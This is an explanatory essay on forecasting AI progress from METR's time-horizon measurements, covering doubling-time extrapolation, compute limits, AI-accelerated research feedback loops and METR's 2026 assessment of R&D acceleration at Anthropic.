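Most projections start from METR's data because it includes time horizons for models going back to 2019, whereas OpenAI's published success rates for unaided work cover only eight months. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) work at the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of advanced AI. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, they admit that METR's trend has flaws but still consider it the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate programming.

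If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the time it takes to reach a target is

months to target = d × log₂(target / h)

Here h is the present horizon and d is the doubling time in months. A forecaster has to choose the starting value, the success rate, the target and the period over which to estimate d, and decide whether d will stay constant. Reasonable people choose differently and get dates years apart.

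### From 12 hours to a working month

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. A working month is 167 hours, or 13.9 times as long, so reaching it takes about 3.8 doublings. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach a working month after 14 months, in April 2027. With a doubling time of 7 months, it would take 27 months, until May 2028.

The starting value matters about as much as the doubling time here, because METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours. At the faster rate, reaching the target takes 18 months if the true starting value is 5 hours and 5 months if it is 66 hours. A line fitted through many models is a safer starting point than the latest record, because a model is more likely to set a record when the measurement overestimates it.

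A second benchmark can also help a forecaster judge whether a jump is noise. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's idea to another set of tasks and gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 38 hours, three times METR's figure, so a forecaster can't take the starting value from one benchmark and the target from the other. But the two benchmarks' growth can be compared. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, METR's estimate doubled, while the WeirdML horizon rose by only about a quarter, from 31 hours to 38. Some of the jump in METR's estimate was therefore probably noise.

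Requiring a higher success rate makes the projected date later. METR's 80% horizons have usually been four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons. If we start from 3 hours 6 minutes, about a quarter of 12 hours, a working month is 5.8 doublings away. That takes 21 months at the faster rate and 40 at the slower, which is 7 and 13 months longer than for a 50% success rate. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a post by someone who works on METR's measure, found a similar delay with earlier data, a few months on the recent trend and around a year on the long-run one.

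This calculation assumes that the two horizons grow at the same rate, as they have in METR's data. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) calculated a doubling time of 6.8 months for the 80% horizon from 2019 to 2025, close to METR's figure for the 50% horizon. METR expects horizons at still higher success rates to follow a similar trend. But the 80% horizon estimated from OpenAI's internal results hardly grew in seven months, although impossible tasks may explain that.

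METR's November update provides a newer starting point. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article that relies on The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The article doesn't give a success rate. If we treat the working week as a 50% horizon of 40 hours and date it to Astra's release in September 2026, a horizon of one working month is 2.1 doublings away.

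If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 40-hour 50% horizon, it is 10 hours. Naam's ECI-based estimate of 26.7 hours would be two-thirds of the 50% horizon, a far smaller gap than METR has usually measured, so 10 hours seems the safer assumption.

| Starting point | Doublings to 167 h | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026, 50% horizon of 12 h | 3.8 | 14 months (April 2027) | 27 months (May 2028) |
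| February 2026, 80% horizon of 3 h 6 min | 5.8 | 21 months (November 2027) | 40 months (June 2029) |
| September 2026, 50% horizon of 40 h | 2.1 | 7 months (April 2027) | 14 months (November 2027) |
| September 2026, 80% horizon of 10 h | 4.1 | 15 months (December 2027) | 28 months (January 2029) |

*The 80% starting values assume the usual ratio between the two horizons.*

If a projection uses the right doubling time, new measurements shouldn't change its date much. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the projected date for the 50% horizon is April 2027 from either starting point. With a doubling time of 7 months, the later starting point gives a date half a year earlier, because the models improved faster than that rate implies. This test favours the faster rate, but it is only a rough one because it relies on a single uncertain measurement at each starting point.

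The question posed at the start was whether METR will report an 80% horizon of 167 hours for a model available by the end of 2027. At the faster rate, models would reach that horizon within weeks of the deadline, so the answer could easily be no even if the trend holds.

### Choosing the period to fit

A line fitted over a long period is slow to reflect a change of pace. Suppose the doubling time was 7 months for five years and then fell to 3.5. Two years later, a line fitted to all seven years of evenly spaced models would still give a doubling time of 5.8 months, which reflects only a fifth of the change in the growth rate. A line fitted to only the last two years would give 3.5 months.

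A short period makes the estimated growth rate noisier. If companies release models at a steady pace, halving the period makes the error in the growth rate about 2.8 times as large, because the line is fitted to half as many points over half the time. One unusually good model at the end can then make the whole line steeper.

Changing the test tasks can change the measured recent trend but leave the long-run trend the same. When METR moved to a larger task suite in January 2026, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which made recent progress look over a fifth faster. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR reused its old values for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them.

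A lasting change of pace is also hard to distinguish from a single jump. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, a post from August 2025, gives a doubling time of about 135 days for that year, compared with about 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. The post suggested that the release of o3 might have been a one-off improvement, with progress since then closer to the old rate, and expected doublings to take about 170 days for the next two years. On that assumption, the 80% horizon would reach one month in 2029. The faster pace continued, so the more recent trend gave the better forecast in this case.

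| Source | What it covers | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 50% horizon, 2019–2025 | 196 days (6.4 months) | 162–223 days |
| *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* | 80% horizon, 2019–2025 | 6.8 months | 6.0–7.8 months |
| METR | 50% horizon, since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 107–161 days |
| METR | 50% horizon, since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) | – |
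| *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* | 2025, up to August | 135 days (4.4 months) | – |
| *WeirdML Time Horizons* | another benchmark, June 2023 to February 2026 | 4.8 months | 3.8–5.8 months |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | their judgement of the current rate, April 2026 | 4 months (Kokotajlo), 4.5 months (Lifland) | – |
| METR, as reported by Faisal | the update of November 2026 | 3.6 months | – |

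METR rounds the 196-day doubling time to "7 months", though it is closer to six and a half. Over 3.8 doublings, the rounding adds two months to a forecast.

Apart from METR's 89 days, estimates of the recent pace range from 3.6 to 4.8 months. Most use the same METR measurements, so they are only partly independent, but WeirdML has its own tasks and gives a similar rate. The 89-day figure looks too fast in hindsight, because the next-fastest estimate, 3.6 months, is about 110 days. About four months is a reasonable central value, and the long-run rate is a sensible slow case.

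### Steady, accelerating and slowing curves

METR uses a steady exponential because it fits best. A straight line and a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a fixed date, both fitted much worse on models released up to March 2025. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of where it will level off.

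But with newer data, Moss found that accelerating and levelling curves fitted about as well as a steady one, so the case for a different shape has to rest on arguments about what drives progress. The table shows how much the shape matters if the first doubling after September 2026 takes 3.6 months. In its three scenarios, each later doubling takes the same time as the one before it, 10% less or 10% more. The 10% is only an illustration.

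| Time from September 2026 | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon of a working month | 7 months | 7 months | 8 months |
| 80% horizon of a working month | 13 months | 15 months | 17 months |
| 50% horizon of a working year | 16 months | 20 months | 26 months |
| 80% horizon of a working year | 20 months | 28 months | 39 months |

*Starting values of 40 hours (50%) and 10 hours (80%). A working year is 2,000 hours.*

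If a target is two doublings away, the shape of the curve hardly affects the forecast, and the starting value matters more. If it is nearly eight doublings away, the accelerating curve reaches it in about half the time the slowing curve takes.

The usual argument for acceleration is that very long tasks require few new skills. Someone who can manage a three-month project can probably manage a three-year one, but being good at one-day tasks isn't enough for either. If the same is true of AI, each doubling of task length will eventually be easier than the one before. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* accepts this but argues that the effect starts at tasks of a few months for people, and at even longer tasks for AI. The post therefore gives only a 10–15% chance that this effect will double the pace before the 80% horizon reaches a month, and reports that Kokotajlo's estimate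 was about 35%.

Readers of the post argued about whether the effect should start sooner. One pointed out that people do long tasks as a series of short ones, including the short task of deciding what to do next, so a team of agents that were good at short tasks might suddenly manage much longer ones. Another replied that an AI may be able to do every part of a project without knowing what the parts are. A third noted that reinforcement learning gets harder as tasks get longer, because an agent might need more than two months for a single attempt at a task that takes a person eight months.

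The last objection is the strongest. Training needs many attempts, and although a company can run them in parallel, it can't learn from one until it ends. Long tasks could therefore be slow to train on even if they are easy for a model that already has the right skills. But agents usually work several times faster than people, which shortens each attempt.

An accelerating curve of the kind in the table reaches infinity in a finite time. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one is 10% shorter than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months. An infinite horizon only means that the success rate stays at or above the chosen level however long the task is.

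But growth can accelerate without ever reaching infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) distinguishes the doubling time from the generation time, which is how long one round of a feedback loop takes. Suppose companies need six months to build each generation of models, and successive generations multiply the horizon by two, four and eight. The doubling time falls from six months to three and then two, but the horizon is finite at every date. It could become infinite only if the rounds also kept getting shorter. A forecaster can therefore use a shrinking doubling time without accepting the date at which a formula like the one in the table breaks down.

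### Computing power as a driver

The main argument that time horizons will grow more slowly is that companies can't keep increasing their computing power, or compute, at the recent rate. Time horizons and training compute have both grown exponentially since 2019. Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that compute growth should slow because larger investments take longer to carry out. A laboratory can rent chips for a $30 million project almost immediately, and can buy up to $1 billion worth in about six months. At $10 billion to $30 billion, it needs a very large data centre or a power plant, which takes two to three years to build. At around $300 billion, someone has to build a new chip factory, which takes four or five years.

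How much this would slow the horizon's growth depends on how much of that growth comes from compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth (range 31% to 71%) and compute for the rest. If the growth rate of compute halved and algorithms kept improving as before, the horizon would grow at 73% of its previous rate, and METR's 131-day doubling time would become 179 days.

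Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, expect a larger effect because in their model algorithmic progress also depends on investment in compute. Researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Given that horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that the two growth rates must be proportional. Halving the growth rate of compute would then halve that of the horizon, raising its doubling time to 262 days.

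The 80% horizon would take 17 months to grow from 10 hours to a working month if it doubled every 131 days, 24 months if it doubled every 179 days, and 35 months if it doubled every 262 days. The disagreement about algorithms changes the forecast by almost a year over just four doublings.

Strict proportionality is probably too pessimistic. It assumes that horizons grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025, but METR's estimates of the doubling time are a third shorter for the period since 2023 than for the whole period. The model also assumes there is no feedback loop in which AI improves software without additional chips. If such a loop is possible, progress could continue through a compute slowdown. The model is still useful as a slow case, because it shows that forecasters can't just assume algorithms will make up for missing chips.

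### The slowdown expected for 2026 or 2027

Some forecasters expected the pace to drop sooner. They attributed much of the fast progress since 2024 to reinforcement learning, which at first used only a small share of training compute. If that share is 1%, a company can use ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning with little increase in its total. Once the share is large, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total. In early 2026, these forecasters thought companies would reach that limit within a year or two and that the doubling time would return to about seven months.

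Even if forecasters who expect a slowdown are right, the horizon will not fall back to the old trend. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months produces 6.9 doublings, compared with 3.4 on the old trend, which makes horizons about ten times as long. A forecaster who expects a slowdown should therefore start from the latest measurements and change only the later doubling time.

By November 2026, the slowdown hadn't appeared. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months was, if anything, shorter than most earlier estimates. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most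 of the change to AI's help with the research and was sure that faster growth in compute wasn't the cause.

METR also saw no evidence of serious limits in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible limits had changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking the conclusion. METR acknowledged that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration.

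The two November results seem to conflict at first, since halving a four-month doubling time would give two months, not 3.6. One likely reason is that the Anthropic assessment included unreleased models, while METR's time horizons cover public ones. Anthropic's pace was also measured with an index of benchmark scores, and nobody has shown that faster growth in that index means equally faster growth in time horizons. If the acceleration is real and general, it should show up in the horizons of models released in 2027.

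In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) found the assessment convincing enough to bring their forecasts forward. The evidence is against a slowdown in 2026, but it can't rule one out in 2027, because the limit on reinforcement learning depends on how much companies already spend on it.

### Stating a range

A single date hides these choices, but combining every fast assumption and then every slow one gives a range too wide to be useful. Changing one assumption at a time is better because it shows how far each one moves the date. If the errors are independent, the forecaster can then square the shifts in each direction, add the squares and take the square root.

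If the 50% horizon is 40 hours in September 2026 and doubles every 4.2 months, the central estimate, it will reach a working month in about 9 months, or late May 2027. An error of a factor of two in the starting value, roughly the width of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 on the larger suite, would move the date by one doubling, or 4.2 months, in either direction. A doubling time of 3 months would move the date 2.5 months earlier, and one of 6 months would move it 3.7 months later. Together, these uncertainties give a range of about 4 to 14 months, or from around the start of 2027 to November 2027.

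The range excludes a two-month doubling time, a return to seven months and a deliberate pause in development, each of which needs its own probability and date. It also applies only to the kind of task METR tests, because ability in other work may grow at a different rate.

### Horizons of months and years

The formula gives a date for a horizon of any length, but *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* advises against extending the trend much past a working month, partly because AI will probably be speeding up research by the time horizons are that long. It describes a one-month task as roughly a new hire's first project, or what a researcher who has just changed teams could do in a month, and acknowledges that METR's measure doesn't define such long horizons precisely.

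Part of the difficulty is that METR times people who are new to a project. That makes sense for a two-hour task, but in a six-month task, most of the work is done by someone who already knows the project well. Companies also rarely give one person a year-long task with fixed instructions. They divide the work among several people and change the goal as they learn more, so it is unclear whose hours should count.

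Longer tasks also tend to be messier. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, METR's original longer tasks scored an average of 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, with none above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. A benchmark could include a month-long task as tidy as the existing ones, such as rewriting a large program in another language, but success at it would be weak evidence that an AI could do a month of research.

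These problems make it hard to choose a target for full automation. Kokotajlo forecasts when an AI developer would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In April 2026, he cut the 80% horizon he thought an AI would need for this from three years to one. At his doubling time of four months, that change alone brought his forecast forward by about six months. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which horizon corresponded to that milestone, or whether any finite one did. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

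## Allowing for AI that speeds up AI research

A trend predicts the future well only while its causes keep growing as before. Past AI progress came partly from human research, which grew steadily. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff numbers at the leading laboratories rose two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. The models of those years did little of the research. If newer models do a lot of it, the amount of research depends on how good the models are, and a forecast based on the earlier growth rate may be far too low.

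AI could speed up AI research once or keep speeding it up. Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months and AI's help then makes research twice as fast. If the effect stops there, the horizon will double every two months. If the resulting better models speed up research again, the doubling time will keep shrinking. The two cases give similar dates for the next two or three doublings but diverge quickly after that.

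### How the feedback loop works

Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three stages:

1. Better models supply more research labour, counting quality as well as quantity.
2. More labour raises total research effort, which also includes the computing power for experiments.
3. More effort leads to better models.

Suppose a new model can debug training code that engineers used to debug themselves. This gives the laboratory the equivalent of extra engineers, so it can prepare more experiments. But it has a limited number of chips to run them on, so total research effort rises by less than labour does. Some of the experiments improve the next model, although the proportion that do falls as researchers use up the easy ideas.

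Cunningham and colleagues describe each link in such a loop by its elasticity, the percentage by which the output rises when the input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the whole loop. If 1% more ability gave 2% more labour, 1% more labour gave 0.5% more effort, and 1% more effort gave 0.6% more ability, the product would be 0.6. A 1% improvement would then lead to a further 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on until the gains faded away. If the product were above 1, each round would be larger than the last.

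### The growth condition

Economists have a standard formula for progress that depends on research:

growth rate of A = c × R^m × A^(−k)

Here A is the quality of the software. If A doubles, a developer needs half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability. R is research input and c is a constant. The exponent m describes how much extra research helps. At m = 1, doubling research doubles the rate of progress, and at lower values some of the extra work is wasted, for example because researchers duplicate each other's experiments. The exponent k describes how much harder progress becomes as the software improves. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from farming to semiconductors, ideas have become harder to find, so steady growth has required more and more research.

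Now suppose that AI does the research and that R rises in proportion to A. The formula becomes

growth rate of A = c × A^(m−k)

Growth accelerates only if m exceeds k, because the extra research must outweigh the rising difficulty. Each doubling of A then takes 2^(−(m−k)) times as long as the one before. The table starts with a doubling time of six months, or fourfold growth a year. This is a little faster than two of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, which put software progress at 3 and 3.5 times a year.

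| | m − k = 0.3 | m − k = 0 | m − k = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.81 times | the same | 1.23 times |
| First five doublings, in months | 6, 4.9, 4.0, 3.2, 2.6 | 6 each | 6, 7.4, 9.1, 11.2, 13.8 |
| Time for five doublings | 21 months | 30 months | 47 months |
| Time for ten doublings | 28 months | 60 months | 182 months |
| Time for any number of doublings | under 32 months | no limit | no limit |

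In the accelerating case, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 32 months, but the calculation becomes unrealistic before then. The twentieth doubling would take three and a half days, and a laboratory needs much longer than that to train a large model and learn from the result.

The exponents would also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on chips. If kernels already achieve 50% of the possible efficiency, they can improve only twofold. Or suppose training depends on two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Eliminating that one's computing needs would halve the total, and progress would then stall until AI could improve the other. The researchers call such episodes growth spurts. The condition is therefore useful for judging whether progress is speeding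 up or slowing down at a given time, but much less useful for predicting where it will end.

### What scarce computing power does to the loop

The assumption that research input rises in proportion to software quality is generous, because research also needs chips for experiments, and better software doesn't by itself create more chips. If labour has a weight of s in total research effort, doubling labour alone multiplies effort by 2^s, and growth accelerates only if s × m exceeds k. In the table's accelerating case, m = 1 and k = 0.7, so m − k is 0.3. With a labour weight of one half, s × m − k is −0.2, and growth slows down.

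A company that spends efficiently will spend on each input in proportion to that input's weight. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If a third is the right weight for researchers' work, m would have to be more than three times k for the loop to accelerate with a fixed stock of chips.

Even this calculation assumes that labour can partly replace computing power. For instance, a team that chooses its experiments carefully enough can learn as much from fewer of them. If there is little room for such savings, the weight of labour falls towards zero as labour becomes plentiful. Researchers have tried to estimate how well one input replaces the other, but Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. They suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff,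 with twice the computing power, and with both. The survey would be cheap, but it would rely on the managers' guesses.

Some improvements also work only in very large models. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise ability only if the developer has enough training compute to exploit them. An automated laboratory might then invent excellent algorithms but have to wait years for the chips to use them. The researchers also offer a more hopeful explanation of the same history, which is that companies were scaling up their models so rapidly that they had little reason to look for algorithms that work well at a fixed size. Such algorithms may exist.

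Revenue drives a slower feedback loop, since better models earn more money, which buys more chips. Benjamin Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But a large data centre takes years to build, so a software loop could run through several rounds before the extra chips arrived. Local opposition also stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

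### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Until late 2026, outsiders had to guess how strong the loop was. Then Anthropic let METR examine its internal data from 12 August to 29 October. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and gains in training efficiency. It also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, according to the passages of METR's text that Mowshowitz quotes.

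METR's assessment, published on 5 November, takes its main measurement from the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This supports METR's overall estimate that the pace of progress has doubled, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the METR staff on the project shared this view, but they disagreed about how to read the evidence.

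Anthropic gave a figure of 1.7 in the technical document for its model Haiku 5.5. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. A single jump followed by a return to the old rate can look like a lasting acceleration for a while. That explanation is less likely with three more models on the steeper line, but a year is a short time for estimating a change of slope.

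### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR had ruled out training compute as the cause of the acceleration, so Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, considers other explanations, such as a burst of hiring, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough. She says any of these might have started the acceleration, but none of them can explain why it lasted. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

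AI progress has sped up before without much help from AI. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures of progress it examined. In the best fit, reasoning models had their own trend line, two to three times as steep as the line for other models. A new training method had steepened the trend while people still did nearly all the research. A similar change in training at Anthropic in 2025 would look the same on a chart as a feedback loop.

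METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, with a lot of uncertainty. The speed-up from AI is therefore smaller than the total acceleration. If the old rate of progress is 1 and the new rate is 1.9, AI contributed 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72. Without AI, progress would have run at 1.18 times the old rate, so AI made research about 1.6 times as fast. Applying the same share to METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives a speed-up between 1.2 and 2.1.

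Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and less by doing work entirely on its own, though METR saw signs that AI's independent work would soon play a larger part. METR also tentatively found that no clear bottleneck would stop progress within 12 months, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, so readers can't check it.

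### Anthropic's response and the objections

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that readers must therefore rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

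In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

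The consultant Markus Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complains that the public got the conclusion without the evidence. The complaint is fair, and it limits how much weight a forecaster can put on the 80% in particular, because most of the reasoning behind that figure is missing. The objection applies less to the benchmark growth, since readers can at least compare the public models with independent benchmarks.

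Anthropic's interests are another reason for caution. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the company planned to sell shares to the public later that month, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving quickly. But METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, although they give it access and free use of their models. Mowshowitz writes that METR's staff had not expected to find a large acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher who follows the question closely, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A conclusion is somewhat more believable when the people who reach it didn't expect it.

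METR itself raises the most serious objections, which concern the index. The AECI consists of tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate progress in other work, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR also says its estimate might be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in the most recent data and the index had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects.

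Anthropic's own safety rules depend on the size of the acceleration. Rodriguez explains that the company had committed to stronger security and closer monitoring by the time AI's contribution let it make two years of progress in one, and that in August it said its models had not reached this point. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. KSL quotes METR's view that the public version of the August report "overall understates" the acceleration. The measurement has an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so it is unclear whether the pace had doubled, and the part due to AI alone was probably smaller. A threshold defined by a growth rate will often be in dispute for months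 after a company reaches it.

### Why people's own estimates are weak evidence

Anthropic's employees gave far higher estimates than METR did. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and one employee's gain is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

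METR distrusted such answers because of its own 2025 trial, which IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* describes. In the trial, 16 experienced developers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had contributed to for years, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers took 19% longer with AI allowed. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

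The developers were wrong about the direction of the effect, which should worry anyone who relies on surveys, but they were off by a factor of only about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff misjudged their productivity by the same factor, the true gain would be 8 instead of 12. The trial alone therefore doesn't rule out a large gain, especially since the models it tested were well over a year old by October 2026.

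METR (2026) reported in February that when it tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The developers who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured benefit too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part, and its time records were unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once. METR thinks AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" about how much. As AI improves, fewer people are willing to work without it, so the cleanest kind of evidence becomes harder to collect as the question becomes more important.

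In May, METR (2026) published a survey that was more careful than a Slack poll. It asked technical workers separately how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable their work had become. The median answer was 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value. The two differ because people use AI for extra jobs they would not have bothered to do by hand, such as a tenth version of a chart. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. That is a much slower rise than Anthropic's polls show, though METR suspects even these answers are too high.

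In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research examines an earlier claim of a fourfold productivity gain. Read literally, the claim means that Anthropic should be as happy with its present situation as it would be if it had no AI but every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considered a gain that large very unlikely. In a review from the same month as its survey, METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic's use of staff answers in an earlier risk report, citing the small sample and the framing of the questions.

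But a large gain in labour could be compatible with METR's result. If labour has a weight of one third in research effort, even a true twelvefold increase in labour would raise total effort only 2.3 times. The doubled pace at Anthropic might mean that staff greatly overestimate their productivity, or that they are roughly right and a shortage of chips is holding research back. The difference matters for a forecast because, in the second case, further gains in labour would add little until the company had more computing power.

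### What the laboratories count

Laboratories also publish measures of how much research AI does for them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that the company's engineers merged 8 times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before 2025. The company adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

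Thomas Kwa (2026) estimated what eight times as much code implies for research. He concludes that, if each line is as useful as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of an Anthropic researcher. In a standard production function, eight times as much code multiplies output by the square root of 8, or 2.8, if coding has a weight of one half, and by 1.7 if it has a weight of one quarter. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion and says that others at METR disagree. The assumption that each line is as useful as before seems the weakest part, since AI systems can easily produce needlessly long code.

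In September, Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who led what, so the index has the same weakness as other measures that rely on an AI judge. The share also doesn't translate directly into research speed. If Claude did that 26% of the work instantly and everyone else worked as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast, because the remaining work, which may well include the hardest parts, would limit the overall speed.

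Anthropic has also compared Claude's research decisions with people's. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. This comparison is more informative than lines of code because it tests judgement, which was a weakness in earlier tests.

OpenAI's "research intern" is weaker evidence about speed, because the company chose a definition that agents can meet while still needing help. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI gave a more useful figure in its July announcement of GPT-5.6, which Cunningham and colleagues quote. The share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The share can't have been more than 1% at the start, so part of the growth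 reflects a tiny base. Still, the company could have used those chips for experiments, so the increase is better evidence than a poll that the models are useful.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

Most of these figures concern how much AI helps now. Whether progress will keep accelerating depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to that help. Cunningham, who works at METR, and colleagues tried to estimate this in September, before METR published its assessment. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without growth in staff or computing power.

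Their calculation multiplies three numbers. The first is the return to research, m/k, which they estimate by comparing how fast software quality and research effort have grown. Both roughly tripled every year, so the ratio is about 1. The second is how much ability, measured by the ECI, rises with software quality. Doubling software quality has the same effect as doubling training compute, which raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. The third is how much research effort rises with each ECI point, which nobody has measured well.

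For the loop to sustain itself, a model 4.5 points better would have to double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so that switch would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive. To estimate the actual gain, the researchers used the claim that AI made Anthropic's engineers four times as productive, though they consider it very likely too high. The index rose 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when the benefit was around zero, to Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%. The researchers concluded that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seemed to be getting stronger.

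The conclusion is less certain than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. The 9% is an average over 16 points, so it would hide a recent increase. If the whole gain had come in the last eight points, it would be 19% per point, above the threshold. The threshold could also be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, in which software improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that rate and the same growth in research effort, the return to research would be about 2 and the threshold would drop to 7%. But the fourfold gain may overstate the increase in research effort, because it is a self-report about engineering tasks, and engineering is only part of research. If effort had only doubled over those 16 points, the gain would be 4% per point.

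Ability at AI research could also accelerate while other abilities don't. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the economy. AI can speed up AI research with only the narrow kind. Improvements to code are easy to verify, so AI may speed up that work long before it speeds up progress on skills such as managing a project or advising a client. Narrow progress could improve broad capabilities too, for example if an automated laboratory discovered how to make models learn from much less data.

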